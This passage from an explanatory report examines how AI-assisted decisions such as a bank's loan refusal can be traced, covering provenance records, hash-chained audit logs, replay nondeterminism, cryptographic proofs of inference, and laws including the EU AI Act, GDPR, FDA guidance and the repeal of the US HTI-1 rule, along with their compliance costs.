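| Delegation | The loan officer acted on behalf of the bank |

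PROV distinguishes usage from derivation. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, the model run used the lending policy, but the recommendation may not derive from it. PROV has no rule for deciding when a derivation exists. If the bank's software automatically writes "derived from" for every document the search program retrieves, the record will include derivations that no one has confirmed.

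### Hash chains and audit trails

The bank keeps its own log, so it could also edit the log after a complaint arrives. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, each log entry includes a fingerprint that covers both its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint:

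*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *H* is a standard hash function called SHA-256. Suppose someone changes "4 months" to "14 months" in entry 500. Its contents no longer match its fingerprint. If the person replaces the fingerprint too, entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A short program can recompute the chain and report the first mismatch.

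However, an insider who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, or delete the last few entries. To prevent this, somebody outside the bank must hold a recent fingerprint. The paper suggests external timestamping services and digital signatures. If the bank deposited its latest fingerprint with an outsider every night, it could secretly rewrite at most the current day's entries. A chain does not protect against entries that were false when written or cases the bank never logged.

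The design in *Audit Trails* has three layers. In the first, small pieces of software send structured events from the tools developers use to train, release and run a model. The second is a store that accepts new events but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Auditors use the tools in the third to check the chain of events and pick out those for one model or period.

The log records people's decisions alongside technical events. A manager who approves a model or waives a normal control must record the reason and the scope of the permission. The bank could then enforce a rule that no model goes live without a recorded approval.

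In one of the paper's examples, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. Investigators could find from the log which model, prompt template and approvals were in force that day. They would still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice, since the order of events doesn't prove that one caused another.

The paper comes with a small Python library, meant to show that developers can add such logging to common tools with little code. The paper leaves for later research whether auditors would use the logs and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour. The library stores fingerprints of customer requests and, optionally, a short preview. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved loan file is the right one but can't restore a lost file, so the bank has to keep the files as well.

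### How much storage this takes

A loan record is mostly text. As an illustration, suppose each record takes 20 kilobytes (KB) and a very large lender makes a million recommendations a day:

1,000,000 × 20 KB = 20 gigabytes (GB) a day, or about 7.3 terabytes (TB) a year.

A few ordinary hard drives could hold that. The bank can also save each policy document once and put only its fingerprint in each record.

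Saving the model's internal computation takes far more space. Suppose the model has 32 layers, each of which produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, and each number takes 2 bytes. For 2,000 tokens, the total is

4,096 × 2 × 32 × 2,000 ≈ 524 megabytes (MB) per recommendation,

or 524 TB a day for a million recommendations. That is about 26,000 times as much as the text records, and the model in this example is small. Nobody could read the saved numbers without the tracing methods described earlier. A bank would do better to save the inputs and run the model again for the few cases that someone challenges.

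### Why replaying a model can give a different answer

Replay works best if the same inputs always give the same output. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes it always pick the most probable token, which should remove the randomness.

Even at temperature 0, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

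The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is handling together. The number of other people using the vendor's server at that moment can therefore slightly change the probabilities for the bank's applicant. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model writes, and everything after that token may differ too. If "decline" and "approve" were almost tied, the recommendation could change. Borderline applicants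 are the most likely to be affected, and they also have good reason to ask for a review.

Engineers can keep the order of addition constant, but this slows the system. Thinking Machines Lab did so and got 1,000 identical answers. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slowdown is larger on some busy systems. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of up to 74% of a server's output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole group slowed by 56%.

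Zhao and colleagues recovered much of the lost speed with a system that processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in groups of a fixed size. It fills any empty places with dummy requests, so the additions always happen in the same order. On three large models, this produced between 15% and 324% more output than the earlier approach. The method works best on a busy server, because when there are few real requests, most of the computation goes to dummies. It could suit a bank that collects applications and processes them overnight.

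These methods don't guarantee the same answer on different hardware or after a software update, so the bank would need to preserve the original hardware and software along with the model. The bank also has to use the repeatable mode when it first makes the recommendation, because if the mode is turned on only for the replay, the answer would be consistent but might not match the one the officer saw.

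If the original run wasn't repeatable, an analyst can feed the recorded output back into the model and check the probability of each token. Rounding changes these probabilities only slightly, so a recorded token with a very low probability would suggest that the bank had used a different model or altered the text. The analyst could also run the application 100 times. If 55 runs gave "decline" and 45 gave "approve", the applicant would learn that the model could easily have approved the application, which the original record could not show.

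### Proving that the bank followed its procedure

Replay requires access to the model, which the vendor may want to keep secret. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed a way for an institution to prove that it followed a declared procedure without revealing the procedure. They wanted outsiders to be able to check that an institution fixed its rules in advance and applied the same rules to everyone. For the loan, the method could work as follows:

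1. Before it takes applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model, *C* = *H*(*w*, *r*), where *w* is the model's weights and *r* is a long random number. Nobody can work out the weights from *C*, and the bank can't later pretend that it had committed to a different model.
2. The bank makes a similar commitment to each applicant's file. It gives the applicant the random number for that file, so that the applicant can check which figures the bank used.
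3. The bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, run on the committed file, gives "decline". Anyone can check the proof, but it reveals nothing else about the model or the file.

The proof would stop the bank from secretly using a harsher model for certain applicants. It can't show that the model is fair, that the bureau's data was correct or that the officer thought about the advice. To judge the model, a regulator would still have to inspect it, but the commitment would guarantee that the bank handed over the right one.

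When Kroll and colleagues wrote, such proofs required far too much computation for large neural networks. They still require a lot, but developers can now produce them for language models. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems take 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each token. The two that report a comparison are 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model without a proof. Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and a few seconds.

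At those rates, proving a 2,000-token recommendation would take between 40 seconds and 30 minutes, which is practical for a disputed loan. The bank would need more than 460 machines running continuously to prove a million recommendations a day at the fastest rate, and nearly 21,000 at the slowest.

Some systems save time by proving less:

- *Sable* (2026) reports proofs that take 40 to 64 times less time than those of an older system, zkLLM, for each weight and token. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, and Sable doesn't yet hide the model.
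- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. The new protocol reveals the values and weights along a path through the network, so it discloses a little of the model and checks only part of the computation.

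Proofs about a model's training are much further from practical use. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to prove the steps it covers for 512 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights, while developers train language models on trillions of tokens.

### Suppliers, silent updates and agents

These methods assume that one organisation can see the whole system. But the bank might buy its lending software from one company, which rents the model from a second company, which runs it on a third company's computers. Jankov and Piernot observe that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs.

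Vendors also update or replace the models they host. If the bank tested the system in spring and the vendor changed the model in summer, the tests are weak evidence about a refusal in November. The bank can ask for a fixed version and written notice of changes. It could also run the same 50 invented applications through the system every week, since a sudden shift in the answers would suggest that something had changed, even if the version number stayed the same.

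Errors are harder to trace when one model's output becomes another's input. *Establishing Data Provenance for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Werder, Ramesh and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of a program that classifies a scan as benign or malignant and passes the result to a second program, which estimates the patient's risk of readmission. The classification may be uncertain, but the second program often treats it as certain. If the estimate is wrong, it may be impossible to tell who is accountable.

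AI agents, which use tools and call other software to carry out tasks, make these chains longer and less predictable. The bank's agent might call a supplier's agent to check the applicant's employment, and that agent might call a third, which searches the web and returns the word "unstable". If the bank logs only the reply, its record contains a damaging claim with no source. To prevent this, every agent would have to pass on a shared case number and log what it received and returned. PROV's delegation relation can represent these handoffs, and a company that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the result.

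A supplier may refuse to share its logs. *Audit Trails* suggests that the supplier could instead provide a signed reference to the relevant entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor with the right to see the entry could later confirm that nobody had altered it. But suppliers have little reason to do even this unless the contract requires it.

Even complete logs may not show which component was responsible for a recommendation. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in software that recommends films and products, where up to nine search methods propose items and a final program ranks them. In one case, *Mary Poppins* missed a user's top ten partly because a search method that had never found the film had boosted competing films. Switching off one component at a time identified at most 7.45% of the cases in which a component was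 responsible. A bank could face a simpler version if two agents both reported the new job as a risk. Removing either report alone would leave "decline" unchanged, so the bank would have to test combinations and rerun every later step each time.

### The gaps in X's published code

The social media company X has published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see. The system ranks posts instead of advising a decision-maker, but it is a useful test of how far outsiders can trace a system from its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each step back from the finished feed through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on something X did not release.

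X's published code shows some rules in full, such as one that drops posts more than 48 hours old. For other parts, it shows the logic but not the numbers. The code combines predictions about likes, replies and other reactions using 30 weights, but every published weight is zero and X sets the real values elsewhere. The models that make the predictions are also missing, so a reader can't tell which behaviour the system rewards.

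When labeling is turned on, X's language model, Grok, gives posts labels such as "spam" and "low quality". The code contains filters that use some of these labels, but it doesn't define the labels. Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help, but running the model again might produce a different label for the same post. X generates the labels once for each post and stores them, so the stored label would be better evidence than a new label from a rerun.

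The release also contained code that the current system no longer runs. Some of it dates from 2023, when X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid badge by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts have been removed or no longer run, but the badge is still an input to the ranking model, and its effect is unknown. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have reported mechanisms X had abandoned if they had not checked which code the system could still run.

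Their findings concern only the released code, and X published a rewritten version in January 2026 that they did not examine. Still, a bank that published its code would probably leave similar gaps. The applicant might see that the software calls a vendor's model and compares a score with a threshold, but not which model and threshold the bank used on 2 November. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that X publish its live settings, a list of the code in use, and a new version whenever the system changes. To reconstruct the recommendation on one person's loan, the bank would also need the record of that day's run.

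### Privacy and security

The most useful loan record is also the most sensitive because it contains the applicant's income, debts and letter, and possibly details about other people. *Audit Trails* recommends storing as little personal text as possible, but a reviewer can't reconstruct a recommendation without the text the model received.

The bank can reduce this conflict by putting only fingerprints in the permanent log and keeping the files in a separate encrypted store, with a deletion date and a record of everyone who opens them. It should add a random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry such as "4 months" and confirm the guess. After the bank deletes a file, the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can reconstruct that case. The deletion date should therefore fall after the applicant's last chance to complain,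 subject to legal rules on keeping records.

Provenance records can also protect privacy. Singh and colleagues point out that an organisation can't fully honour a request to delete personal data unless it knows where the data went. A bank that had passed the applicant's file to three suppliers would need a record of those transfers to get every copy deleted.

Organisations have a security reason to withhold some details. If X published its exact moderation rules, coordinated groups could learn to avoid them. Loan applicants who knew the precise thresholds could adjust their answers. But Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders can't judge from the release whether the need for secrecy justifies a particular gap. A bank could give an auditor the full record and each applicant only their own. This would protect the thresholds better than publishing everything, and the auditor could still check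 them independently.

The log also monitors the bank's staff. The officer who spent 42 seconds on the advice may have decided carelessly, or may have already read the file. If managers judge officers by that number, officers will learn to leave the page open longer, and the record will become weaker evidence of how they decide.

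## What do laws require, and what does compliance cost?

Laws mostly require organisations to document an AI system and keep records of its use. They rarely require anyone to explain the model's computation, and none of the regimes in the table below prohibits a model merely because people can't interpret it. A bank can therefore usually comply without sacrificing performance to use an interpretable model. The main cost is staff time, and estimates of that cost vary widely.

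| Regime | What someone must be able to trace | Who gets the information | Is the computation explained or documented? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Events during use, design choices, training data, and the system's role in a decision | Regulators, deployers and, for the last item, the affected person | Documented | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
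| GDPR | How an automated process used someone's data to reach a result | The affected person | Explained in plain terms | In force |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance | Purpose, inputs, methods, validation, and gaps in a patient's data | The clinician | The clinician must be able to review the basis; nobody has to trace the computation | Final since January 2026; not binding |
| Canada's guideline for banks | A model's data, design, testing and use | The bank's own reviewers and its regulator | Documented, with more explanation for riskier models | Starts on 1 May 2027 |
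| Pentagon's "traceable" principle | Methods, data sources and design | "Relevant personnel" | Documented | Policy since 2020 |
| US health-record rule HTI-1 | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Hospitals and clinicians | Documented | Ends on 28 December 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits, so it covers the bank's loan system. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that builds the system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

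Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it runs. It specifies what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. A lender could argue that logging times, version numbers and scores is enough, although nobody could reconstruct a language model's recommendation without the prompt and the retrieved documents.

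Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and a similar rule covers deployers. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. Storage is a minor obstacle because the logs are mostly text. But where no other law sets a longer period, six months could be too short for an applicant who learns a year later that the credit bureau confused them with someone else.

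Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required inputs. If the system has features that help explain its output, the instructions must describe them. It is debatable whether the provider must build such features.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output and override it. The article governs what the system's design makes possible, so the loan officer who agreed after 42 seconds may have had all of these abilities without using them.

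Regulators can see much more than the officer. The provider must keep technical documentation for ten years, including the system's general logic, its main design choices and the origin of its training data. The applicant has no right to these files. Article 86 gives people a narrower right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

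The bank could probably satisfy Article 86 by writing that its system recommended refusal, that an officer reviewed the file and agreed, and that the main elements were the applicant's short time in the job and high repayments. The article doesn't clearly require the bank to explain how the model weighed those elements. If the bank took them from a language model's stated reasons, it might not know whether those elements had affected the recommendation.

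The EU has postponed most of these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amending law (the Digital Omnibus), the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Orrick attributes the delay partly to major difficulties with technical standards. Without a standard for logs, for example, a provider has to guess what will satisfy Article 12.

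The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. According to Orrick, a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank could install a system in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the new duties, which gives vendors a reason to sell early and banks a reason to avoid improvements. Systems for public authorities, such as a benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

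### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Until then, the applicant's strongest legal claim in the EU comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated process makes a significant decision about them. For years lawyers disagreed about how much information that meant. The EU's Court of Justice gave its fullest answer in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

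A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. She asked how the agency had reached that result. The court ruled that the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

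The bank can easily give that explanation for its scorecard by telling the applicant that two more months in the job would have been enough. If the bank used a language model, it could rerun the file with a different job length. This costs much less than tracing the model's internal computation and gives the applicant something to act on.

The duty is to explain the procedure the bank "actually applied", and a plausible reason written by a language model doesn't describe that procedure if it had no effect on the model's advice. On this reading, the GDPR requires a faithful explanation, at least of the main factors, although the court did not discuss language models.

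The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and the bank would point out that an officer signed the refusal. That defence has been weaker since 2023, when the same court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR right may therefore still apply when an officer routinely accepts the advice. If the officer actually makes the decision, Article 86 of the AI Act will provide much of the missing protection.

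In the United States, the applicant would rely on the credit law that requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal.

### The FDA's test for clinical software

Medical software is subject to a different kind of rule, under which a developer can face lighter regulation if its software is transparent. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which functions qualify. If a tool is not a device, its developer doesn't need the FDA's clearance to sell it.

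The law sets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and its recommendations must be for health professionals, not patients or their carers. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers do four things:

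1. State the software's purpose, who should use it and for which patients.
2. List the medical information it needs, and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it has to be.
3. Describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, including its methods, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies.
4. Show the clinician relevant facts about the particular patient, along with anything that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

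Suppose a tool recommends a lower dose of a blood thinner. The first three items are the same for every patient and could go in a manual, but the fourth is specific to this patient. It might be a warning that the last kidney test is eight months old. The doctor can use that warning and the published evidence to work out whether the lower dose makes sense.

None of the four items requires the doctor to follow the model's computation, and the guidance accepts machine learning as a method that a developer may describe. The FDA seems to treat "basis" as the evidence and patient data that support a recommendation. A doctor can check these without knowing how the software used them, just as an officer can check whether the bank's policy supports a refusal. This check is a sensible test of whether the advice is sound, but it provides only weak evidence of what caused the advice. A large neural network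 that draws on hundreds of entries in a patient's record may fail even this test, because no doctor could weigh them all independently.

The guidance excludes time-critical decisions, because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A tool that warns of a stroke or sepsis within minutes is therefore a device, however good its documentation. To sell it, the developer has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. For less urgent decisions, developers can instead let clinicians check the basis of the advice.

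The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version, which generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. A doctor who sees a single answer has less to compare it with, so the quality of the stated basis matters more.

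### Canada's banks and the Pentagon

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has a guideline on model risk, E-23, that takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers AI models as well as traditional ones. The regulator expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, document their data and design, test them before use and monitor them afterwards, with more scrutiny for riskier models. The information goes to the bank's reviewers and the regulator, and the guideline gives a refused applicant no new right to an explanation.

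The US Department of Defense adopted "traceable" as one of five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under this principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be auditable. The principle does not list required records or give outsiders access. The department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes rapid adoption but apparently does not repeal the principle, so it is unclear how much the principle affects practice.

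### HTI-1's 31 facts about predictive tools

The United States recently introduced a detailed documentation rule and then removed it, so its cost can be compared with the evidence that anyone used it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies software for electronic health records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. In January 2024 ONC issued a rule called HTI-1, which required certified software to supply facts about its decision-support tools.

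Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's repeal, says there were 31 such facts for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score. They included who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed, and how it would be maintained and monitored. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, adds that the information had to be in plain language and that developers could display it directly or link to it. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks. The facts covered a tool's origins but could not show why it had flagged a particular patient.

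ONC, which calls the 31 facts "source attributes", promoted the scheme at first. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed removing the requirement. It adopted the removal in a final rule, HTI-5, in October 2026, and the change takes effect on 28 December.

### Why ONC removed them

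The proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025), gave several reasons:

- Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information during care.
- ONC had found no published research showing that the facts helped hospitals to choose or use AI. It concluded that the benefits it had forecast were not appearing.
- The duty applied to certified health-record companies but not to other technology companies with similar products, and ONC lacked the authority to treat them all alike.
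- Developers considered the rules a burden that held back innovation, and a 2025 executive order told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified any of the facts. This is weak evidence that nobody had. Hospitals began to receive the software only at the start of 2025, less than a year before the proposal. The claim about clinicians came from a letter the vendors' association sent in April 2025, about three months after the information became available. The proposal cited no survey of hospitals and no count of how often people opened the pages. Vendors could presumably have supplied such counts, but they had an interest in the rule's removal.

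Even a reliable count of clicks could mislead, because a hospital committee that reads the facts once and rejects a poor tool may affect thousands of patients but adds only one to the count. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on this part of the proposal opposed the removal, and that some said the real readers were the teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. ONC's 2024 advice to clinicians had also directed them to their leaders.

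Nonalgorithmic recounts that in the final rule, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but said that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that the cost discouraged investment. ONC also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for a federal anti-discrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, said it was still studying the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

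The argument about the FDA is incomplete because many clinical tools escape FDA review on the grounds that clinicians can supposedly review the basis of their recommendations. HTI-1 required developers of certified software to supply some of that basis, such as the intended use, the data and the test results. The FDA still recommends that they supply it, but its guidance isn't binding, and a developer that considers its tool exempt doesn't need the agency's approval first. The objection about unequal treatment is fair, but it could equally support extending the duty to the other companies if Congress gave an agency the power to do so.

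Hospitals can now ask for the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. Large hospitals with expert staff will probably manage this better than small ones. The repeal may not save developers much work. If 100 hospitals each sent a developer a different questionnaire that took 20 hours to answer, the developer would spend 2,000 hours answering them, more than ONC's highest estimate of the hours the repeal would save per product each year.

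Even the full set of facts could not have replaced records of use. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Records that the campaign group Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Finding this out required records of both the AI's output and the human decision that followed, which a description of the training data would not contain.

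### How much of the $1.55 billion belongs to the AI rule

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the saving ONC expects from the whole rule. The rule removed 14 certification criteria and revised seven others, and many of these changes had nothing to do with AI. ONC estimated the saving from the decision-support changes separately in the proposed rule.

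| Step in ONC's estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to build the decision-support functions in the first place | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| Annual upkeep, at 12% of those hours | 264 | 552 |
| Upkeep that the change would save, at 80% | 211 | 442 |
| Annual hours to update the facts and manage risks | 0 | 1,370 |
| Hours saved per product each year | 211 | 1,812 |
| Saving per product at $139 an hour | about $29,000 | about $252,000 |
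| Annual saving for 232 products | $6.8 million | $58.4 million |

The high figure is more than eight times the low one, mainly because the work depends on how many tools a developer supplies. The upkeep percentages are ONC's assumptions, not measurements. Developers have already spent the initial hours and won't recover them through the repeal.

The midpoint for the decision-support changes is $32.6 million a year, about 20% of ONC's total of about $167 million a year for the proposal. The midpoints of ONC's ranges add up to that total. The same share of the proposal's present value of $1.53 billion is about $300 million.

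The decision-support changes may account for a larger share of the savings in the final rule. ONC had proposed to remove 34 criteria, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that it scaled back the plan significantly. Yet the total saving rose slightly, to $1.55 billion, which Pennic gives as equivalent to $108.1 million a year. If the decision-support estimate stayed the same, its midpoint would be about 30% of that annual figure, or roughly $470 million of the total. ONC seems to have converted annual savings into present values differently in the two rules, so $300 million to $470 million is only a rough range for the decision-support savings. At these midpoints, other changes account for over $1 billion of the total saving.

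ONC's calculation also left out what hospitals and patients might lose. The only cost it counted in the proposal was $284,132 for the time people would spend reading the rule. When ONC introduced HTI-1, it estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, or $300 million a year. At the midpoint cost, 11% of those savings would have covered the cost of the duty. The $3 billion was a speculative upper estimate and may have been far too high, but after less than a year of experience, ONC counted no savings at all.

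Hospitals may receive little of the saving. ONC assumed that developers would mostly invest the money in new technology rather than directly lower their prices.

### Estimates for the AI Act

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's costs comes from a 2021 study that the European Commission ordered from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The estimate is for a high-risk system that costs 170,000 euros to develop, made by a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work.

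| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Records and information for users, the two items closest to traceability, come to 8,017 euros, or less than 5% of the development cost. Most of the rest is for work a careful bank would do anyway, such as testing whether its loan model is accurate.

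A company may also need a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for building and checking its products. The study estimated that this would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and about 71,000 euros a year to maintain. A large bank probably has most of these procedures already, but a start-up with one product could spend more on them than it spent on the product.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used these figures to predict that the law would cost Europe 31 billion euros over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It also warned that a small company with one high-risk system could face costs of 400,000 euros, which is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. Researchers at CEPS replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems,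 and only to companies starting from nothing. They added that many companies already had a quality management system.

CEPS's researchers had the stronger argument about the economy as a whole, because a cost that falls on a small share of systems can't reduce all AI investment by the same percentage. The critics' point about small companies is harder to dismiss, and lawmakers partly accepted it in the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick, the new law extends simplified documentation and lower caps on penalties to companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than 150 million euros in annual turnover (or 129 million on the balance sheet).

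The 2021 figures could also be too low, because they predate the final text of the Act and the spread of products built on another company's language model. The bank would now have to get version numbers, test results and notices of changes from its vendor, and the negotiations might take longer than the paperwork. The high-risk duties haven't started, so all these figures are forecasts. ONC's estimates for a much narrower duty reached $252,000 a year per product, which suggests that such forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about staff time.

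### Trade secrets

Most of the required information reveals few valuable secrets, though developers often object that tracing would expose them. A rival could not copy a sepsis tool just by learning who funded it or which patients it was tested on. The objection is more serious for model weights and source code, but none of these regimes requires a company to publish them. Under the AI Act, a regulator can see the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and the documents and tests have proved insufficient.

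Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the Court of Justice held that a country can't settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance like this. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

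This protects both parties reasonably well, but it is slow. The Vienna court sent its questions to the Court of Justice in 2022 and got an answer in 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. Few customers who are refused a contract would persist that long. The authority or court also needs someone who can understand the disputed material. If a company is worried about showing its model even to the authority or court, it could use the cryptographic proofs described earlier to confirm which model it ran, though not whether the model was fair.

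Someone who collects enough explanations can work out a simple model. The bank's scorecard has four factors with three levels each, so there are 81 possible combinations. An outsider who learned the outcome for each could reproduce every decision without seeing the points. But each applicant learns the outcome for only one combination. The scorecard was also fitted to this bank's borrowers, so it may work less well for a rival bank. A model with thousands of inputs would be much harder to copy this way.

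### Gaming

The other common objection is that people who know the rules will exploit them. How serious this is depends on what an applicant can change and whether the bank can check it. Suppose an applicant learns that two more months in the job would be enough to qualify, and waits. If staying longer in a job makes people more likely to repay, the bank gains a better customer. If it only goes along with other signs of stability, waiting improves the score without reducing the risk, and time in the job gradually becomes a worse predictor of repayment. An applicant who lies about the start date is committing fraud, which the bank can detect by asking the employer.

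Credit scoring provides some evidence that disclosing the main factors in a score does little damage. FICO has long published the approximate weights of the categories in its scores, such as 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed, and lenders still use the scores widely. The main way to improve a payment history is to pay bills on time, so advice on raising a score is mostly advice on being a better borrower. However, FICO keeps the exact formula secret, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing every threshold.

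The objection is much stronger for fraud detection, because a fraudster who learned which transfer pattern had triggered an alert could avoid it next time. The AI Act reflects this difference by excluding systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit assessment. A bank can therefore keep its fraud rules confidential and still owe the loan applicant an explanation.

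## Do people adopt AI systems only when they can trace the advice?

People often adopt AI systems whose advice they can't trace. Most banking executives in a 2026 survey said their banks already used generative AI in decisions, and staff at one hospital relied on a sepsis alert that none of those interviewed fully understood. Professionals have said since at least 1981 that they want explanations, but studies of their behavior suggest that experience with a system, evidence of its accuracy and colleagues' opinions often matter more than an explanation of each recommendation.

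### The precondition argument

Read as a prediction, the claim that accountability must come before adoption rests on this argument:

1. Professionals have to answer for the outcomes of their decisions.
2. They can't answer for a decision if they can't trace the advice behind it.
3. They therefore won't adopt systems whose advice they can't trace.

*Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* states that clinicians want to trace at least part of a tool's reasoning so that they can keep their share of responsibility for the final decision.

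Professionals generally answer for outcomes, though they usually share that duty with an employer. They may not need to trace an AI system's advice to do so, because they can defend a decision with their own evidence, such as a lending policy or an examination of the patient. Even if they did need a trace, they might still adopt a system without one. People sometimes use tools they couldn't defend, because their employer expects it, the tool saves time or nobody asks questions.

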